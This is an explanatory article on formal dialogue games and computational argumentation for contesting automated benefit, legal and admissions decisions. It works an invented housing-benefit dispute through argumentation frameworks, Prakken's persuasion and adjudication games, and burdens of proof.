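# Formal dialogues between people and machines about whether a decision is legally or morally sound

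## What does it mean to argue with a machine about a decision?

A dialogue game is a set of rules for a conversation in which each utterance counts as a move. The rules determine which moves a speaker may make at a given point, what each move commits the speaker to, and who wins. Philosophers built the first modern dialogue games to study bad arguments. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law then used them to model legal disputes, and some now want to use them to let a person and a computer program argue over whether a decision about that person was right. "Right" can mean lawful or morally defensible, and a decision may be only one of these.

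In an invented case, Anna receives housing benefit from her city. One month she earned an extra 450 euros. Claimants have to report extra income on a form, and the city has no form from her on file. Its rule lets it stop the benefit when a claimant has not reported extra income above 200 euros in a month, unless the missing form is not the claimant's fault. A learned model, which is a program that learned from past examples how to sort cases instead of following written rules, recommended stopping the benefit. The city followed the recommendation and stopped it for three months. Anna, who has a child, says she posted the form.

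### Explanation, justification and contestation

If Anna asks how the city came to stop her benefit, she is asking for an explanation. A good one would describe which entries in her file the model used, how much each one affected the result, and which official signed the decision. If she asks why stopping the benefit was right, she is asking for a justification, and the city would have to cite the rule, the 450 euros and the missing form. Contestation would mean telling the city that it made a mistake, giving her reasons, and expecting it to pay again if her reasons hold.

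Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, separate the first two in much the same way. An explanation tells people how the decision was actually reached, and it succeeds when they understand. A justification offers reasons that the affected person can find reasonable. The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer had earlier held that a justification must appeal to some outside norm, legal or ethical. Tajouri and colleagues drop this requirement and make justification depend on the recipient's acceptance. This looks risky. In their own example, a firm screens out job applicants who live outside one affluent neighbourhood and tells them that it hires nearby to support the local economy. Some applicants may well accept this reason, but the firm may still be discriminating against them. It seems better to count any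 reasons why a decision is right as a justification, whether or not they caused the decision, and then to argue about whether those reasons are good.

The causes of a decision are especially likely to differ from the reasons that justify it when a learned model is involved. Prakken (2024), in *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?*, his inaugural lecture at Utrecht University, discusses a program that correctly predicted in 79% of cases whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Follow-up research on such predictors found that the phrases most indicative of a violation included "district prosecution office" and "the first applicant", which no judge could give as grounds for a judgment. Suppose, similarly, that the model in Anna's case gave weight to her postcode because claimants there had more often failed to report income. An honest explanation would have to mention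 the postcode, even though a justification could not use it. The decision might still be justified by the rule and the missing form. This concern predates learned models. Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, note that early researchers on expert systems already wanted explanations to contain justifications as well as a trace of the program's steps.

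Contestation is close to what the technical literature calls recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what the person believes. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct and asks what to change, so Anna would learn to send her next form by registered post. Someone who contests the decision believes it was wrong when the city made it. Many writers name contestability as a goal of explainable AI, but *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that few have spelled out what an explanation must do to make contestation possible. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, says that policy and design frameworks tend to assume that explainability leads to contestability.

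Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for the standard explanation methods. A counterfactual explanation, for example, states a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Anna's would be that her benefit would have continued if a form had been on file. If such a statement clashes with common sense, it can show that the model goes wrong somewhere among cases similar to hers, but not that it went wrong about her. For that, Freiesleben and colleagues say, she needs evidence that the city recorded a fact about her incorrectly, that it neglected a fact which would have overruled the rest, or that equally well-supported models disagree about her case. This seems right about grounds for reversal, though it slightly undervalues the counterfactual. Anna at least learns from it that the outcome depended on the form, so she knows which receipt to look for.

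She also needs the city to have kept the relevant records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. She needs the city's reasons too. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system.

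### Legal and moral quality

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately consider only disputes about facts, not disputes about the decision maker's norms. That covers Anna's argument about her posted form but not the one about her child. The rule doesn't mention children, so by bringing up her child she is questioning whether a city should take three months of housing money from a family over one form, even if the rule allows it.

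French university admissions show what happens when an institution answers the wrong one of these complaints. Tajouri and colleagues study Parcoursup, the national platform that has matched school leavers to degree programmes since 2018. Its designers defend it as fully compliant with the law, which rejected applicants mostly do not dispute. They object on grounds of merit, because they believe good students deserve places on the courses they choose and they see good students turned away. Even a sound proof that the platform is legal does not answer that objection. Roughly 23,000 appeals a year go to the regional education authorities, and many candidates get a standardised reply.

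Still, legal and moral questions overlap, because legal rules contain words that somebody has to interpret. Prakken's lecture has an example close to Anna's. One benefits law made late applications inadmissible unless the applicant had a reasonable excuse. The designers of a computer system had to turn "reasonable excuse" into something a program could check, so they decided that an application up to seven days late was excused and anything later was not. But that choice belongs in the end to a judge, who will often look at the circumstances. If a judge once excused an applicant who was ill, lawyers may disagree about whether to excuse one whose child was ill. They argue the point by weighing the applicant's health or family life against the agency's interest in processing applications efficiently. Moral considerations thus enter through the interpretation of a legal phrase, and "not the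 claimant's fault" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable excuse". A clever lawyer might even use it to bring Anna's child into the legal argument, for example if the child was in hospital in the week the form was due.

### Arguments and the ways to attack them

An argument here consists of premises, a conclusion, and a step from the premises to the conclusion. The city argues that it may stop Anna's benefit because she earned more than 200 euros extra and no form is on file. Unlike a mathematical proof, this argument is defeasible, which means that further information can defeat it even if no one reasoned badly.

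An attack can land on any part of the argument. Xydis, Castagna and colleagues, in *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, give the usual names.

- **Undermining** denies a premise. The form is on file after all, under a misspelt surname.
- **Rebutting** argues for the opposite conclusion. The benefit should continue, because a child would otherwise lose her home.
- **Undercutting** denies the step. It is true that no form is on file, but Anna posted one, so the rule does not apply to her.

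Undercutting differs from the other kinds of attack because a speaker can do it while conceding every fact the other side has mentioned. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues illustrate this in *Computational Models of Legal Argument* with a stolen bicycle. Mary was the original owner, but John says the bike is his because he bought it. Mary's side replies that he did not buy it in good faith, because he paid only 20 euros. Nobody disputes that John bought the bike, but the purchase no longer supports his claim to own it. When John's side corrects the price to 25 euros, Mary's side concedes the correction but keeps its argument, since 25 euros is, it says, still suspiciously cheap.

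An argumentation scheme is a template for a pattern of argument that recurs across subjects. The standard example is argument from expert opinion, in which a claim is taken as plausibly true because an expert asserts it and it falls within the expert's field. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which test the points where arguments of that kind tend to fail. For expert opinion, these include whether the person is really an expert in this field, whether the expert has something to gain, and whether other experts disagree.

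An official who stops a benefit on a model's recommendation relies on a close relative of this scheme. The model recommended stopping, the model is usually right about such cases, so stopping is probably right. Much the same critical questions apply. Did the model's training examples include forms that went missing in the post? Did any of its inputs bear on who was at fault for a missing form? If none did, its recommendation is no evidence about the exception, which is what Anna disputes. A claimant with no legal training would struggle to come up with that objection alone, but a list of critical questions could lead her to it. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a lending system that responds to this kind of objection. It refuses a loan because experts regard applicants with more than two recent defaults as likely to default again. The applicant replies that an illness caused the defaults and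 that all payments since have been on time. The system then accepts that the experts' generalisation may not hold here and offers a review. One project in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) proposes using schemes and critical questions to analyse moral debates too.

### Which arguments stand

When several arguments attack one another, somebody has to work out which of them survive. The most widely used tool for this is the argumentation framework of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which, and can be drawn as dots joined by arrows. It leaves out what the arguments are about and whether an attack undermines, rebuts or undercuts.

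For Anna's dispute, take three arguments:

- **A**: the city should stop the benefit, since no form is on file.
- **B**: the rule does not apply, since Anna posted the form.
- **C**: Anna's postal receipt is not genuine.

B attacks A because it is an argument that the rule does not apply. C attacks B because the receipt is Anna's evidence of posting. There are no other attacks.

A semantics, in this field, is a criterion for choosing which arguments to accept together. Any sensible one will demand that the chosen set be conflict-free, so that no member attacks another. That alone settles little: {B} is conflict-free, and so is {A, C}, and so is the empty set. The grounded semantics adds the idea of defence. A set S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. Write F(S) for the collection of all arguments that S defends. Now start from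 nothing and apply F again and again:

- F(∅) = {C}. The empty set can defend only arguments that have no attackers, and C is the only one.
- F({C}) = {C, A}. The sole attacker of A is B, and C attacks B.
- F({C, A}) = {C, A}. Nothing new appears, so the procedure stops.

The result, {A, C}, is the grounded extension. C and A stand, B falls, and the city's decision survives.

It survives only for now. Suppose the post office confirms the receipt, which gives us an argument D that attacks C. Running the procedure again gives {D}, then {D, B}, and stops. B stands again and A falls, even though D does not attack A directly. C stood earlier only because nobody had answered it, which is all that "standing" means in such a framework. The calculation gives the state of the debate so far and does not establish that Anna forged a receipt. A bare graph of attacks also cannot represent the burden of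 proof, which determines whether the city must prove the forgery or Anna must prove the posting.

The grounded semantics is also cautious, perhaps too cautious. Suppose one argument is that the benefit should continue because a child needs a home, another is that it should stop because the city must treat all claimants alike, and each attacks the other. Both have attackers, so F(∅) is empty and the procedure accepts neither. Other semantics would permit either position without choosing between them. Either way, the framework identifies a moral stand-off but leaves it unresolved until somebody gives a reason to rank one consideration above the other.

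### Kinds of conversation

The verdict depends heavily on which arguments are considered, so it matters who can add them. Xydis and colleagues distinguish one-way systems, in which a user can inspect a program's arguments and the information behind them but change nothing, from two-way systems, in which what the user says alters the information the program reasons with and sometimes its rules. Anna could inspect A in a one-way system, but she would need a two-way system to add B, and only then could she be said to argue with the machine.

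What counts as a sensible thing to say in such an exchange depends on what the exchange is for. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, a review of the field, borrows a formulation from Lauri Carlson: logic defines when a proposition is true, and a dialogue system defines when an utterance is appropriate, which it is if it furthers the goal of the dialogue. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's classification of dialogues, from 1995, goes by goals as well. It has six types:

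- **Persuasion**: the participants disagree, and each tries to bring the other round (Anna and the city on whether the rule applies).
- **Inquiry**: they lack an answer and pool what they know to find the best-supported one (what happened to the form?).
- **Information-seeking**: one has information that the other needs (what does the city have on file?).
- **Negotiation**: their interests conflict, and they look for a deal both can live with (one month's stop instead of three).
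- **Deliberation**: they face a practical choice and have to agree on a course of action (how should Anna report income from now on?).
- **Quarrel**: they fight, with words in place of fists.

Walton and Krabbe did not mean the list to be complete, and real conversations shift from one type to another. Anna's first call to the city would probably start as information-seeking. When she hears that no form has arrived and says that this cannot be true, the call becomes persuasion, or inquiry if the official is patient.

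### How the field arose

Scholars in the Middle Ages studied rule-governed disputation, but the modern work probably began in 1970, when the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed studying fallacies by writing dialogue rules that forbid them. The rule a speaker must break to commit a fallacy then shows what is wrong with it. Hamblin presented a game called H, and a successor, Jim Mackenzie's DC of 1979, became the model for several computer programs. Stephen Toulmin had laid separate groundwork in 1958 by urging logicians to look at how people argue in law, where a claim rests on data and a general warrant and is always implicitly open to exceptions.

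The first practical programs in law largely ignored this. They applied rules to facts, which was already useful to benefits offices. Dutch research from the 1980s and 1990s, which Prakken's lecture cites, found at least one legal defect in over half of the decisions on social assistance applications, largely because officials got lost in complicated conditions and calculations. A program that only applies rules does not get lost in this way, but it cannot argue that a special case calls for departing from them. Dialogue games became popular in AI and law in the 1990s, after work that Thomas Gordon published in 1993. According to Prakken's review, this was because researchers had come to see legal reasoning as bound by fair and effective procedure as well as logic. On that view, a ruling against Anna could follow logically from the file and still be defective because nobody let her answer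 the claim about her receipt.

Some of this research has reached the public. Floris Bex and colleagues built an online tool for the Dutch police, who receive tens of thousands of complaints a year about fraudulent web shops. The tool constructs arguments that a case is fraud, such as that the goods never came, and arguments that it isn't, such as that the shop has a well-known quality mark. It then computes which side wins and advises people whether to file a complaint.

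Learned models then brought a new difficulty, because they contain no explicit rules to argue about. Akata and colleagues complained in 2020 that modern AI often leaves users unable to dispute a decision. Their paper set the agenda for Hybrid Intelligence, a Dutch research programme across six universities that aims to build machines that work with people instead of replacing them. One doctoral project in the programme, Utrecht University's *Explaining data-driven decisions with legal, ethical or social impact to end users*, took up the subject of this report almost word for word. According to its description, opaque models prevent critical examination of "the legal or moral quality" of decisions. The university advertised the post in *PhD position in Hybrid Intelligence* (2020), with Prakken, Davide Grossi and Bart Verheij as supervisors. The plan was to treat a model's training data as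 precedents and argue from them as lawyers do, without looking inside the model. Such explanations may not match what the model computed, but they could still be useful in justifying a decision, since a claimant can check whether the cited cases resemble hers. The project ranked its questions by difficulty, and the hardest was how to make explanation a two-way interaction between the system and its user.

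Later work goes beyond explanation. The Lorentz Center's *Hybrid Argumentation and Responsible AI* (2025), a spring workshop in Leiden, defined hybrid argumentation as people and AI systems giving each other reasons for and against their positions and improving each other's arguments. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) want the machine to be able to change how it makes decisions if an objection succeeds. They think computational argumentation suits this task better than the static systems now in use, which cannot take in objections. A program that conceded Anna's point but still kept her benefit stopped would not meet their standard.

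## How does a formal dialogue game work?

Prakken's 2006 review describes the parts that persuasion dialogue games share. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) had already combined them in a game between a proponent, who defends a claim, and an opponent, who challenges it. In Anna's dispute, the city is the proponent because it claims it was right to stop her benefit.

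### The parts of a game

A formal dialogue game has two languages and a logic. The topic language contains sentences about the matter in dispute, such as "Anna posted the form", and their denials. The communication language contains the things players can do with those sentences, such as claiming one or asking for reasons to accept it. The logic determines what counts as an argument and when one argument defeats another. Usually, an argument defeats another if it attacks the other and is not weaker.

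Some games add a context, a fixed body of knowledge that neither player may dispute. In a legal dispute, this typically includes the relevant laws. If Anna's context contained the 200-euro rule, she could argue about whether the rule covers her case but not deny the rule. She probably also couldn't argue that it should be set aside when a child may lose her home, so designers who want to allow moral objections should put little into the context.

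The protocol is a function P that takes the context K and the dialogue so far, d, and returns the set P(K, d) of moves allowed next. The dialogue ends when this set is empty. Designers often use a separate function, T(d), to specify which player or players may move next. Outcome rules determine the winner. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the outcome depends only on the players' own statements. The proponent wins once the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins once the proponent retracts it, so a player who refuses to give in never loses. Courts need different rules because a judge may convict a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end.

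Commitment rules keep track of what each player has publicly accepted. A player need not believe what he is committed to. The suspect, for example, may know he is guilty and still be committed to what he has said. This helps when one player is a program, because nobody has to settle what it believes before holding it to its earlier statements. In most games, a claim commits only the speaker. In Mackenzie's game DC, silence counts as consent, so a claim also commits the hearer until the hearer challenges it. Under that rule, unless Anna objected, she would be committed to the city's statement that no form is on file. This seems a bad rule for a dispute between a claimant and an office that sends out such letters every day.

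### Attacking and surrendering

Prakken's game has five kinds of move. In the table, φ stands for any sentence of the topic language, and A and B stand for arguments.

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it | Change in the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | why φ | concede φ | adds φ |
| why φ | argue A, where A concludes φ | retract φ | none |
| argue A | why φ, where φ is a premise of A; or argue B, where B defeats A | concede φ, where φ is a premise or the conclusion of A | adds the premises and conclusion of A |
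| concede φ | none | none | adds φ |
| retract φ | none | none | removes φ |

Each move after the opening one replies to one earlier move by the other player, not necessarily the latest. One can therefore read a dialogue in the order in which the players spoke, or as a tree in which each move branches from the one it answers. Nobody can reply to a concession or a retraction, so these moves end a line of dispute. Players may go back to an old move and try a different reply, but they may not give the same reply to the same move twice or attack a point they have conceded.

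### Who is winning?

At any stage of the dialogue, every move that is not a surrender is either "in" or "out". A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it, or if all the attacking replies to it are out. Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has answered is in, since it has no attacking replies. The proponent is currently winning if the opening move is in, and the opponent is winning if it is out.

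Anna's dispute might have six moves, each a reply to the one before. The table gives their statuses after the fourth, fifth and sixth moves.

| Move | After move 4 | After move 5 | After move 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The city claims that stopping the benefit was justified | out | in | out |
| 2. Anna asks why | in | out | in |
| 3. The city argues from the 450 euros and the missing form | out | in | out |
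| 4. Anna argues that the rule does not apply, since a genuine receipt shows that she posted the form | in | out | in |
| 5. The city asks why anyone should believe that the receipt is genuine | | in | out |
| 6. Anna argues that it is genuine, since the post office has a record of it | | | in |
| **Current winner** | **Anna** | **the city** | **Anna** |

Each column is computed from the bottom up. After move 4, nobody has answered Anna's argument, so it is in. It attacks move 3, which is therefore out. Move 3 was the only attack on Anna's question (move 2), so the question is in, and the city's claim, which it attacks, is out. The city then asks about the receipt in move 5. That move is in, so move 4 is out, move 3 is in again, move 2 is out, and the city's claim is back in. The post office's record puts move 5 out, and the four statuses above it change again.

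At move 5 the city takes the lead just by questioning the receipt, without offering evidence that it is false. That is reasonable for one question, but a player can keep asking why about every new premise. The city could next ask why anyone should trust the post office's record, and continue until Anna gives up. Prakken calls this filibustering. Designers can limit it by placing some facts in the context, or by bringing in a third party who can make the questioner argue instead.

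Every status changes with each new move only because the tree has no branches. Suppose Anna had given two replies to move 3, one about the posted form and one about her child, who was in hospital the week the form was due. The question about the receipt would then switch only the posting argument to out, so move 3 would stay out and Anna would stay ahead. She could also concede the 450 euros without harm, because that is a premise, and she would surrender to the argument only by conceding its conclusion.

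Any finite dialogue has exactly one assignment of statuses that fits the rule, because one can start from the unanswered moves and work back. An endless chain of attacks would have two, one with the odd-numbered moves in and the other with the even-numbered moves in.

### Games over fixed information

Logicians also use argument games, in which a proponent and an opponent exchange only arguments. *Argumentation Without Arguments* (Prakken, 2010) warns against confusing these games with dialogues. In an argument game, all the arguments and attacks exist before play begins, and the players are a metaphor for calculating which arguments stand.

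In the version for grounded semantics, the proponent opens with the argument being tested, and the players then take turns answering each other's last argument. The opponent's answers must be at least as strong as the arguments they target, while the proponent's must be stronger. The proponent also may not repeat an argument. A player with no answer left loses. The tested argument is justified if the proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whatever the opponent plays.

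In Anna's argumentation framework, A was the city's argument, B was Anna's about posting the form, and C denied that her receipt was genuine. The city plays A, Anna's side plays B, the city plays C, and Anna's side has no answer. A is therefore justified, which matches its membership in the grounded extension. If the framework also contains D, the post office's confirmation, Anna's side answers C with D and the city has no answer. But D has to be in the framework from the start, because players can't add new arguments during the game.

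In a dialogue, a player can add premises, and move 6 depends on this. In *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, which adds a judge to the game, Prakken (2008) calls argument games static because they work on a fixed body of information, whereas the players in a dialogue usually create the information as they go. But Prakken had found in 2001 that when players can add premises to an argument game, the rules may leave the proponent no way to win even though the premises put forward so far support the proponent's claim.

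### What winning has to do with logic

Anna should not be ahead in the game when everything said so far supports the city. Some designers, including Gordon, prevent this by applying a separate logical procedure to the information presented so far to decide the winner. Prakken preferred to build the logic into the replies, and proved that this gives the same result under certain conditions.

The proof relies on a graph of arguments that the players build as they talk. An answer to a why-question extends an earlier argument backwards, so Anna's moves 4 and 6 form a single argument, in which the post office's record supports the receipt, which supports her claim that she posted the form. An argument is defended if none of its premises faces an unanswered why-question and its speaker has not retracted any part of it. After move 5, only the city's argument is defended. After move 6, both are,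 and Anna's defeats the city's.

The theorem applies to finite dialogues in which no player has surrendered and the players have put forward every relevant argument. In such a dialogue, the proponent is currently winning if and only if the graph contains an argument for the proponent's claim that is justified on the basis of the defended information.

Both conditions are necessary because players can surrender when nothing obliges them to. Suppose that after move 6 Anna is tired of the dispute and concedes that the city was right to stop her benefit. The city's claim is now in because she has surrendered to it, so the city wins. But her argument about the receipt is still undefeated, and on the logic alone the city should have lost.

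A different version of the dispute shows why unmoved arguments matter. The city argues that it may stop Anna's benefit because her form had not arrived by the deadline of 5 March. Anna replies that she posted it on 3 March. The city answers that this is impossible, since it did not send her the blank form until 10 March. If Anna says nothing more, the city is winning. Yet the city's two statements together support an excellent argument that nobody has made, which is that the missing form was not Anna's fault because the city sent her the blank form after the deadline.

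Prakken acknowledges that the condition about unmoved arguments is strong. Experienced lawyers might come close to meeting it, but a claimant on her own probably would not. So if a program that keeps score in such a game reports that the city is winning, this shows only that the city has played better so far. In principle, the same program could also search for arguments that follow from what both sides have already said and show them to Anna, which would help her more than the score.

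The proof also assumes that supporting a premise with a further argument never changes which argument defeats which, so it doesn't cover logics in which an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. In such a logic, Anna might weaken her case by backing a good receipt with a badly kept record.

### Strict and liberal protocols

The liberal protocol in this theorem lets a player speak whenever the other is silent, answer any earlier move, and try as many different replies as they like. It relies heavily on the players' goodwill, since it doesn't stop them from attacking a line of argument that the other side has abandoned.

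At the other extreme, a player makes one move per turn, must answer the move just made, and gets only one reply to each move. This saves time but can be unfair. In the dispute about the deadline, Anna uses her one reply to the city's argument to say that she posted the form. When the city later reveals that it sent the form late, she can no longer use that fact against the city's argument.

Prakken proposes two intermediate protocols. Under strong relevance, an attacking move is legal only if it changes the status of the opening claim, and the turn passes as soon as the speaker is winning. After move 4 Anna could not add the argument about the hospital, because she would already be winning. She could use it after move 5 in place of the post office's record, or later if the city rebutted the record. Under weak relevance, a move is also legal if it gives the speaker an additional way of winning,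 so Anna could put both arguments in one turn and the city would have to defeat both. Prakken suggests this for debates in which the parties cannot answer each other immediately, as in parliament. It would also suit a benefit dispute conducted by letter.

Other designers have restricted the moves in different ways. Prakken compared the systems by running the same short dispute through each. Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga grants the airbag but cites newspaper reports of airbags that inflated without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology, and Olga adds that the car's top speed is very high.

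In Walton and Krabbe's system a player can attack an argument only by challenging its premises, because the logic is deductive. Olga therefore has to challenge an unstated premise, that a car with an airbag is safe. If she accepts both this premise and that Paul's car has an airbag, she must also accept that his car is safe. Anna would face the same difficulty, since she accepts that she earned the money and wants to argue from an exception.

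Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool developed protocols that also regulate the players' honesty or caution. A "thoughtful" player, for example, may assert something only if the player's own beliefs and the other side's commitments together contain an acceptable argument for it. When Prakken ran the quarrel under one of these protocols, only one side could develop any arguments, and the dialogue ended without agreement. His own game handled nearly all of the quarrel, which is not very surprising because he adapted the example from the paper in which he introduced the game. A more serious objection, at least for Anna's purposes, is that outsiders cannot check whether a move was legal under the Toulouse and Liverpool protocols without knowing what the player believes.

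Commitments offer a more public way to enforce consistency. Suppose the city says that no form is on file, then later argues that the form on file lacks a signature. Prakken considers a rule that forbids any move that makes the speaker's commitments inconsistent. Mackenzie instead lets the other player demand that the speaker give up one of the conflicting statements. Mackenzie's rule would help Anna more, because it exposes the contradiction. A ban can also stop a player from defending a justified argument. Prakken constructs a dialogue in which the player cannot complete the defence without contradicting an earlier statement.

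His game is less suited to cross-examination. A prosecutor may ask an alibi witness whether she is a student, then whether the day was in the summer holiday, and only then whether all students are away at that time. The early questions work because the witness cannot see what they are for. The prosecutor could not ask them in a game where every move must identify its target.

### Building arguments from assumptions

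In Prakken's game, players put forward whole arguments. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) lets players contribute smaller pieces. It uses assumption-based argumentation, in which a framework consists of a language, rules, assumptions, and at least one contrary for each assumption. An argument uses rules to derive its conclusion from assumptions. It attacks another argument if its conclusion is a contrary of one of that argument's assumptions.

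The city's rule could allow it to stop the benefit if the claimant had more than 200 euros of extra income, no form is on file, and the claimant is at fault. "The claimant is at fault" would be an assumption, with "the claimant is not at fault" as its contrary. To attack the city's argument, Anna has to derive that contrary, for instance from a rule that people who post their forms on time are not at fault.

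After the opening claim, a player can state a rule, an assumption or a contrary, or pass. Neither player has to stay on one side. Fan and Toni illustrate this with two jurors from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, who work out together whether a boy accused of murder should go free. One juror claims that he is innocent, and the other supplies the rule that he is innocent if nobody has proved him guilty. Both then help build the case against him from two witnesses' testimony, and both help refute it. Similarly, an official could supply the rule that Anna needs to complete her argument. Prakken's game does not let players build an argument together.

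The rules, assumptions and contraries that the players have stated form an argumentation framework, and the dialogue is successful if its opening claim is acceptable in that framework. Fan and Toni prove that certain kinds of dialogue always succeed. For the grounded semantics, their main conditions are that the players have used each statement everywhere the protocol allows, that the defence of the claim has answered every completed counterargument, and that the defence never relies on an assumption that it also attacks. If the players explore several lines of defence, only one line has to meet the conditions on the defence.

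They prove similar results for two less cautious semantics. One accepts any admissible set of arguments, which is a set that does not attack itself and attacks everything that attacks it. Under this semantics, a dialogue for either side can therefore succeed in the moral stand-off between a child's need for a home and equal treatment of claimants.

Success depends on what the players have said, and they may even have made up their rules. Honest players can also leave gaps, as the jurors do. They reject the first witness because the second contradicts her, and then reject the second because of poor eyesight. But if the second witness saw badly, the contradiction hardly discredits the first. Neither juror raises this, and their rule about contradiction contains no assumption for an objection to attack. The dialogue still satisfies all the conditions, and the boy's innocence counts as acceptable.

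The theorems show that a claim is acceptable if its dialogue meets the conditions, but Fan and Toni leave open whether every acceptable claim has such a dialogue. If Anna's defence failed to meet the conditions, that would not prove her claim unacceptable.

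## How are a judge and the burden of proof modelled?

If Anna takes her dispute to an appeal board, the board decides the outcome, so the city can no longer avoid losing by refusing to concede, as it could in pure persuasion. Prakken points out in his 2008 model of adjudication that the parties to a legal procedure should try to persuade the adjudicator, not each other. A model of such a procedure therefore needs a third player, and its designer has to work out what that player may do.

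### Early games and procedural justice

The judge had little or nothing to do in the first legal games. The main interest was procedural justice, the idea that the quality of a legal decision depends on how people reached it as well as on its content. Toulmin had made a similar claim about reasoning outside mathematics, where he held that an argument is valid if someone can defend it in a rational dispute, whatever its logical form.

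Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game, from 1993, models the stage before a civil trial at which the parties find out what they disagree about. Bench-Capon and colleagues give a simplified example. The plaintiff says the parties have a contract because the defendant answered an offer with "I accept". The defendant admits this but says the reply went on to propose payment 30 days after delivery, whereas the offer had asked for payment on delivery. The plaintiff agrees that such a mismatch would matter but denies that the defendant ever proposed the 30 days. The game ends there, and the court has to decide what the defendant proposed. During the game, a program acts as referee by rejecting irrelevant arguments, working out which arguments currently prevail, and holding the players to some of the logical consequences of what they have said.

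In *Foundations of Argumentation Technology*, Gordon calls such a program a mediation system and contrasts it with a computer judge. He expected little fundamental opposition to a mediation system because it leaves a human judge in place. But the Pleadings Game ends before the judge's main work begins.

Hage, Leenes and Lodder (1994) argued in *Hard cases* that no legal conclusion in a hard case is true or false until the parties have argued it out, and that the course of the argument determines which it is. They also concluded that no single set of dialogue rules suits every dispute, because the rules of a legal procedure are themselves part of the law. The judge in their model only declares a party's claim true or false. Lodder's later game DiaLaw (1999), which also models how people establish the law in a concrete case, has two players and no judge.

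On one view, procedure alone makes a legal conclusion correct, so a board that followed its own rules could never be wrong about Anna. According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, Hage and Lodder took inspiration from this view without endorsing it. The view has some appeal for a phrase like "not the claimant's fault", whose meaning people may have to settle by arguing, but much less for the question of whether Anna put a form in a postbox.

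### A game with three players

Prakken's model has a plaintiff, a defendant and a neutral adjudicator. In Anna's case, the city can play the plaintiff, since it has to defend its decision before the board. The dispute has two phases. In the argumentation phase, the parties argue much as they do in his two-player game, and the adjudicator mostly supervises. In the decision phase, the parties are silent and the adjudicator settles the dispute. The adjudicator has five moves.

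| Move | Phase | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| illegal *m* | argumentation | Rules that move *m* breaks the law of procedure, for example because the evidence came too late |
| burden(φ, *p*) | argumentation | Requires party *p* to offer evidence for φ |
| pass | argumentation | Gives the turn to the party who is currently losing |
| argue A | decision | Puts forward an argument, which may attack a party's argument or one of the adjudicator's own |
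| terminate | both | Ends the argumentation phase the first time and the whole dispute the second time |

Whenever a party finishes a turn, the adjudicator first checks whether each move was lawful, then rules on any question about who must offer evidence, and then decides whether the parties should continue. Neither party can reply to a ruling on legality or on the burden of proof, and an appeal would start a new dialogue. If the defendant concedes the main claim, or the plaintiff withdraws it, the adjudicator has to end the dispute and cannot change the result.

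In the decision phase, the adjudicator reviews the arguments the parties have made. Anything the adjudicator does not challenge counts as accepted. To reject a premise that nobody disputed, the adjudicator argues against it. To reject an argument that would be too weak even if unopposed, the adjudicator uses an undercutter. When two good arguments conflict, the adjudicator can put forward a priority argument, which gives a reason to prefer one of them and so stops the other from defeating it.

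Many priority arguments rest on legal principles lawyers usually follow, which prefer a specific rule to a general one, a later rule to an earlier one, and a higher authority's rule to a lower authority's. If a national statute barred cities from stopping a family's housing benefit over missing paperwork, the board could rank the statute above the city's rule, and Anna's point about her child would become a legal argument.

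The plaintiff wins if the opening claim is "in" when the dispute ends, without the adjudicator ever announcing a winner. Anyone can therefore, in principle, check whether the verdict follows from the arguments.

Prakken illustrates the model with an imaginary claim for 500 euros under a sales contract. The defendant denies having signed the contract and adds that she was insane at the time, which a court document appears to confirm. The plaintiff has a laboratory report that the document is a forgery, but he submits it too late and the judge excludes it. He then argues that he could not have known of her insanity because she looked normal. The judge makes just two arguments in the decision phase. The judge uses a priority argument to prefer the plaintiff's evidence about the signature, and an undercutter to argue that her normal appearance is not enough to show that he could not have known,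 since he could have checked the court's register. The defendant wins, but the same set of arguments would have favoured the plaintiff if the judge had admitted the laboratory report.

### Three burdens of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean several things. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor) separates three of them, and *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (Prakken and Sartor, 2018) defines each by who would lose on a point under certain conditions.

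The burden of production falls on the party who loses the point if nobody offers evidence for it. The standard is low, and some lawyers require only a "scintilla" of evidence. If Anna had this burden and offered no evidence that she posted the form, the board would have to rule against her on that point without weighing any evidence.

The party with the burden of persuasion loses the point if the evidence is balanced at the end. In civil cases, that party usually has to show that a statement is more probable than not. In criminal cases, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A board that rules against Anna because she has not met this burden may just be unsure whether she is telling the truth.

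The tactical burden falls on the party who would probably lose if the proceedings stopped now. Neither the law nor the judge assigns it, and it can pass back and forth many times. In Prakken's game, it always falls on the party who is currently losing, so when Anna produces her receipt and starts winning, the city has to respond.

In civil cases, a party who makes a legal claim normally has the burdens of production and persuasion for the facts that ordinarily support it, and the other party has both burdens for any exception. In criminal law, the two burdens can fall on different parties. A defendant accused of murder who claims self-defence must offer some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence.

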